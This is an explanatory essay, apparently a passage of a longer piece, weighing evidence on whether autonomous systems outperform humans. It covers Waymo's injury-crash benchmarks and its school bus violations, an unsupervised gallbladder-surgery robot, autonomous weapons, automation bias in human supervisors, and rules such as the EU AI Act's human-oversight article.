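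*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) partially checks these results by comparing the mix of crash types among all operators of driverless cars with the mix among human drivers (ADS stands for automated driving system). If driverless cars reduce one type of crash more than the rest, that type should make up a smaller share of their total, and the paper finds that the shares agree with Waymo's rates. This method needs no mileage figures, but it cannot establish that driverless cars crash less often, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

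### Building a fair human benchmark

Comparing all reported collisions could make the same taxis look much more dangerous, because driverless operators must report even very minor ones to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, while human drivers often report nothing. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. NHTSA estimates that people don't tell the police about 60 per cent of the crashes that only damage property and 32 per cent of those that injure someone. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags.

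Its human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where the taxis operate. It covers only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the taxis use, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where the taxis drive most. The benchmark rate for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be misleading for both.

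Waymo also raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers to allow for unreported crashes. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and the reduction would fall from 82 to 74 per cent, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the correction. The serious-injury comparison has no such correction. Its weakness is that Waymo needs a police report to confirm that an injury was serious, and marks the case as unknown if it cannot get one. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the number of Waymo's serious-injury crashes would double to six, though the reduction would still be about 90 per cent.

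Crash rates are also comparable only if they count the same thing, either crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had a crash after 100. A driverless taxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has done as well as those two drivers, but comparing it with the rate of one crash per 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous. Waymo avoids this error by counting crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers.

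The benchmark includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars. This makes sense for a city that wants to know how the taxis affect its traffic, but a passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and an ordinary one would rather have a comparison with sober professional drivers. Waymo says no public data exist for this. Newer cars seem to explain little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for drivers in general, and 90 per cent lower than for people driving recent models with modern safety features.

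The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night. None of the five areas gets much snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts point out that the taxis use only city roads the company has already mapped. The results are therefore good evidence about Waymo's taxis in those cities, but much weaker evidence about a driverless lorry on a mountain pass or another company's software.

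Waymo's researchers wrote the main crash studies, and the reinsurer Swiss Re worked with the company on the insurance study. But peer-reviewed journals published the crash studies covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculations. The estimated reduction in injury crashes has also changed little, from 80 per cent in the first of those studies to 82 per cent in the latest figures.

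A lower injury rate per mile could still lead to more injuries if people travelled more, just as accurate weapons could kill more civilians if armies used them more often. Waymo argues that total driving would have to grow by more than 80 per cent to cancel out the benefit, and it considers such growth unrealistic. But the break-even point depends on which journeys the taxis replace. At Waymo's injury rate, taxis that replaced 100 miles of human driving could cover about 560 miles before injury crashes increased. If their passengers would otherwise have taken a train, every taxi mile would add some risk to the roads.

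### Why deaths are too rare to compare

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate of fatal crashes among American human drivers at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At a rate of 1.25, human drivers would have had about 3.4 fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 3 per cent chance of covering that distance without a fatal crash, and about a 15 per cent chance of having at most one. That distance is therefore just long enough for a record of no fatal crashes to suggest that a fleet is safer than human drivers, but too short if there has been even one.

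Measuring a moderate improvement would take much more driving. A fleet with half the human rate of fatal crashes would have to drive about 2 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing a statistically significant difference. The national rate includes rural highways where Waymo does not operate, so these figures are only a rough guide. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it includes them in its serious-injury category instead of reporting them separately.

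Waymo has reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what its software would have done. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but reconstructing human crashes cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

### The taxis and the school buses

Some dangerous driving does not appear in crash figures because, by luck, nobody gets hurt. Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign. In Atlanta in 2025, a Waymo taxi drove around such a bus near where children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported that the company said it had updated its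 software by 17 November, but that the Austin school district had counted 20 violations by 1 December. The district asked Waymo not to operate while children were getting on and off buses, and the company refused.

In December, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to correct the fault with a software update, but the violations continued. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 to find out whether the fix had failed. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has improved the vehicles' behaviour and has received no citations for these violations since March.

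Arkin's case for robots relies partly on their obeying rules more consistently than people do, and here a robot repeatedly broke a simple rule. It is less clear whether the taxis broke it more often than human drivers do, because nobody has built a benchmark for violations like the one for crashes. When a Waymo taxi passed a stopped bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, five other vehicles did too. A human driver who misunderstands the rule affects only one car, while a fault in shared software can affect thousands, but one successful update can also correct them all.

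Later that January, a driverless taxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, after she ran into the road from between two queued cars. The taxi had been travelling at 17 miles per hour and braked before it hit her, and she reported minor injuries, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). A human driver might have hit her at a higher speed, or might have slowed down earlier on seeing a line of parents' cars outside a school. Crash rates cannot show what a human driver would have done in a single case, and federal investigators were still examining the collision in March.

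### A robot surgeon and eight gallbladders

Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) explains that robots already take part in almost a quarter of operations in the United States, but a surgeon controls every movement. A team led from Johns Hopkins University has tested a much more independent robot, described in *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The robot carried out part of a gallbladder removal on eight pig organs it had not encountered before, and succeeded every time without human intervention. The researchers call this operating "fully autonomously", but it was autonomous only in the sense of being unsupervised, since the robot did not choose whether to remove a gallbladder.

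The robot uses two learned programs. One watches the operation and gives instructions in ordinary language, and the other turns each instruction into movements. If the first program detects a mistake, it replaces the next instruction with a correction, such as moving the left gripper closer. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the team trained the system on about 18,000 demonstrations with more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some demonstrations, a person deliberately put the robot in a bad position, for example by missing a grasp, and then showed how to recover.

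The robot needed this training, since it corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science. In one case, the clip applier moved toward two tubes at once, and the planner redirected it to one. A corrected mistake need not harm a patient, so the number of corrections alone is not a reason to reject the robot. But it does mean that the result depends on the robot detecting its mistakes before it cuts something it can't repair.

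Eight successes in eight trials are also too few to show that the robot rarely fails. A robot that failed in 30 per cent of operations would still have about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding eight times in a row. To be reasonably confident that the failure rate was below 1 per cent, researchers would need about 300 trials without a failure. Surgeons in the United States perform this operation about 700,000 times a year, so even a 1 per cent failure rate would mean about 7,000 failures a year.

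High reliability is harder to achieve in long operations. The phase that the robot performed has 17 tasks. If it succeeded at each task 99 per cent of the time, and one failure ruined the operation, it would complete only 84 per cent of operations. To complete 99 per cent, it would have to succeed at each task about 99.94 per cent of the time. This is why the team put so much effort into recovery from small mistakes.

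The trial covered only clipping and cutting the duct and the artery. For *ImitateCholec*, a dataset on the same phase, people dissected the tissue beforehand to make both tubes clearly visible, and excluded about 10 per cent of the organs because of abnormal anatomy. If the trial prepared and selected its organs in the same way, it left out some of the cases in which a surgeon's judgement matters most. The team did test the robot with red dye in place of blood, a condition absent from its training, but an organ outside the body does not bleed or move as the patient breathes.

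New Atlas reports that the robot was slower than a surgeon and that its makers regard it as a proof of concept. An earlier robot from the same laboratory had operated on a live pig in 2022, but The Independent notes that it needed specially marked tissue and followed a rigid plan. Two later projects gave the surgeon a larger role. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) describes tests of robots that manage the thread while a surgeon stitches. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, published in July 2026, describes humanoid robots that surgeons controlled remotely. None of these studies tested whether patients would be safer with an unsupervised robot than with a surgeon.

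### Weapons without error rates

Operators of driverless cars have to report their crashes, but no comparable public reporting system exists for autonomous weapons. The clearest examples of these weapons attack other machines. The Phalanx system shoots down missiles, and Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives into it.

Evidence of autonomous attacks on people is much less certain. In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The panel said the drones were programmed to be able to attack without a data link to an operator. But it did not say that any drone had chosen a human target by itself or killed anyone. The manufacturer said that an operator had to approve each attack.

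A drone can strike without a data link to its pilot and still hit a target the pilot chose. In Ukraine, pilots sometimes select a vehicle and let software steer the last part of the flight, so that jamming cannot stop the attack. An investigator with only the wreckage may be unable to distinguish this from an attack in which software chose the target. Outsiders therefore struggle to confirm or refute campaigners' claims that armies are already deploying autonomous weapons.

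Software that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon, although it may strongly influence who dies. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that Israel's army had used a program called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Humans then approved the attacks. The magazine's anonymous sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, although they knew the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The army disputed this account and described its software as a tool for cross-referencing intelligence.

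Even if it is accurate, the 10 per cent figure describes errors in Lavender's recommendations, not in attacks, so it is not an error rate for autonomous weapons. It also lacks a human benchmark, so it doesn't show whether officers working without Lavender would have misidentified fewer people or more. To test Arkin's prediction properly, researchers would need to know how often robots and soldiers wrongly attacked people in similar situations, and what those soldiers could have done with the robots' sensors. Outsiders have no military records comparable to the millions of police records that Waymo's researchers used.

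### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

The usual alternative to an unsupervised robot is one with a human supervisor, so it matters how good supervisors are. People tend to trust automated advice too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer that usually alerted them to important events. These students missed 41 per cent of the events it didn't flag, while students without the computer missed only 3 per cent of the same events.

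Experts make this kind of mistake too. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to about 46 per cent. Experience helped, but wrong suggestions still misled many radiologists who were competent to reject them.

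These participants had to give an answer each time, but a supervisor who mostly watches may stop paying attention. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its safety driver had been looking at her phone. Even an attentive supervisor may have too little time. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen.

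The Austin school bus incident of January 2026 was different, because the human made things worse. The taxi stopped correctly, then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant replied "No", according to Land Line's report on the investigators' preliminary findings, and the taxi then drove past. Waymo's taxis therefore have some human help, though a remote assistant could not intervene quickly enough if a child ran into the road. The company's crash figures measure the performance of software that makes split-second decisions alone and sometimes refers slower ones to a person.

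A supervisor can do harm by overruling a machine's correct decisions. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. Its supervisor corrects half of the mistakes but wrongly overrules 1 per cent of the correct decisions. That leaves 50 of the machine's mistakes and adds 9 of the supervisor's, so supervision reduces the total from 100 to 59. If the machine gets only 10 decisions wrong, the same supervisor leaves 5 mistakes and adds about 10, which raises the total from 10 to about 15. A supervisor therefore has to be more careful about overruling a machine that makes fewer mistakes.

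This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but they often aren't. If an officer can only cancel an attack, a wrong intervention means a missed target, while a correct one may save a family. A supervisor with a veto can then be worth having even if she makes more mistakes than the weapon. In Austin, an assistant who could only tell the taxi to keep waiting would have delayed some passengers without putting any children at risk. Surgery is less simple, because stopping halfway can itself harm the patient.

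### What regulators accept

American regulators do not require that a human be able to stop every decision a driverless car makes. Federal rules do not require its driving to be approved before it goes on the road, although NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls. Some states require permits. California suspended the permits of Cruise, another driverless-taxi company, in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. A human driver had hit her first and thrown her into the car's path. The car stopped, then tried to pull over, which makes roads safer after most collisions but was the wrong choice with her underneath it.

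Regulators can also permit driverless cars on some roads and not others. Waymo recalled vehicles in June 2026 because they could enter areas closed for roadworks. In November, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's taxis from freeways after similar incidents there, according to the Albanian news site Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026). Such restrictions fit the evidence, because Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways and its good results on city streets don't justify letting its taxis use them.

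Other rules still require a human to be ready. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that keep themselves in lane, lets the driver stop steering but requires the system to hand back control when it reaches its limits. The driver then has to understand the situation after a time when she had no reason to watch the road.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act takes a more general approach, requiring companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. These duties will apply from December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

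Article 14 requires human oversight that suits the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, but it does not require a person to approve every decision. A company could formally comply by giving a tired employee a stop button and a warning about automation bias, but the cockpit and mammography experiments suggest that it should also test how many mistakes the employee catches. It could insert known errors into the work, much as airports show security staff images of fake weapons among real luggage. Armies could test their officers in the same way, but the Act does not oblige them to, because it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes.
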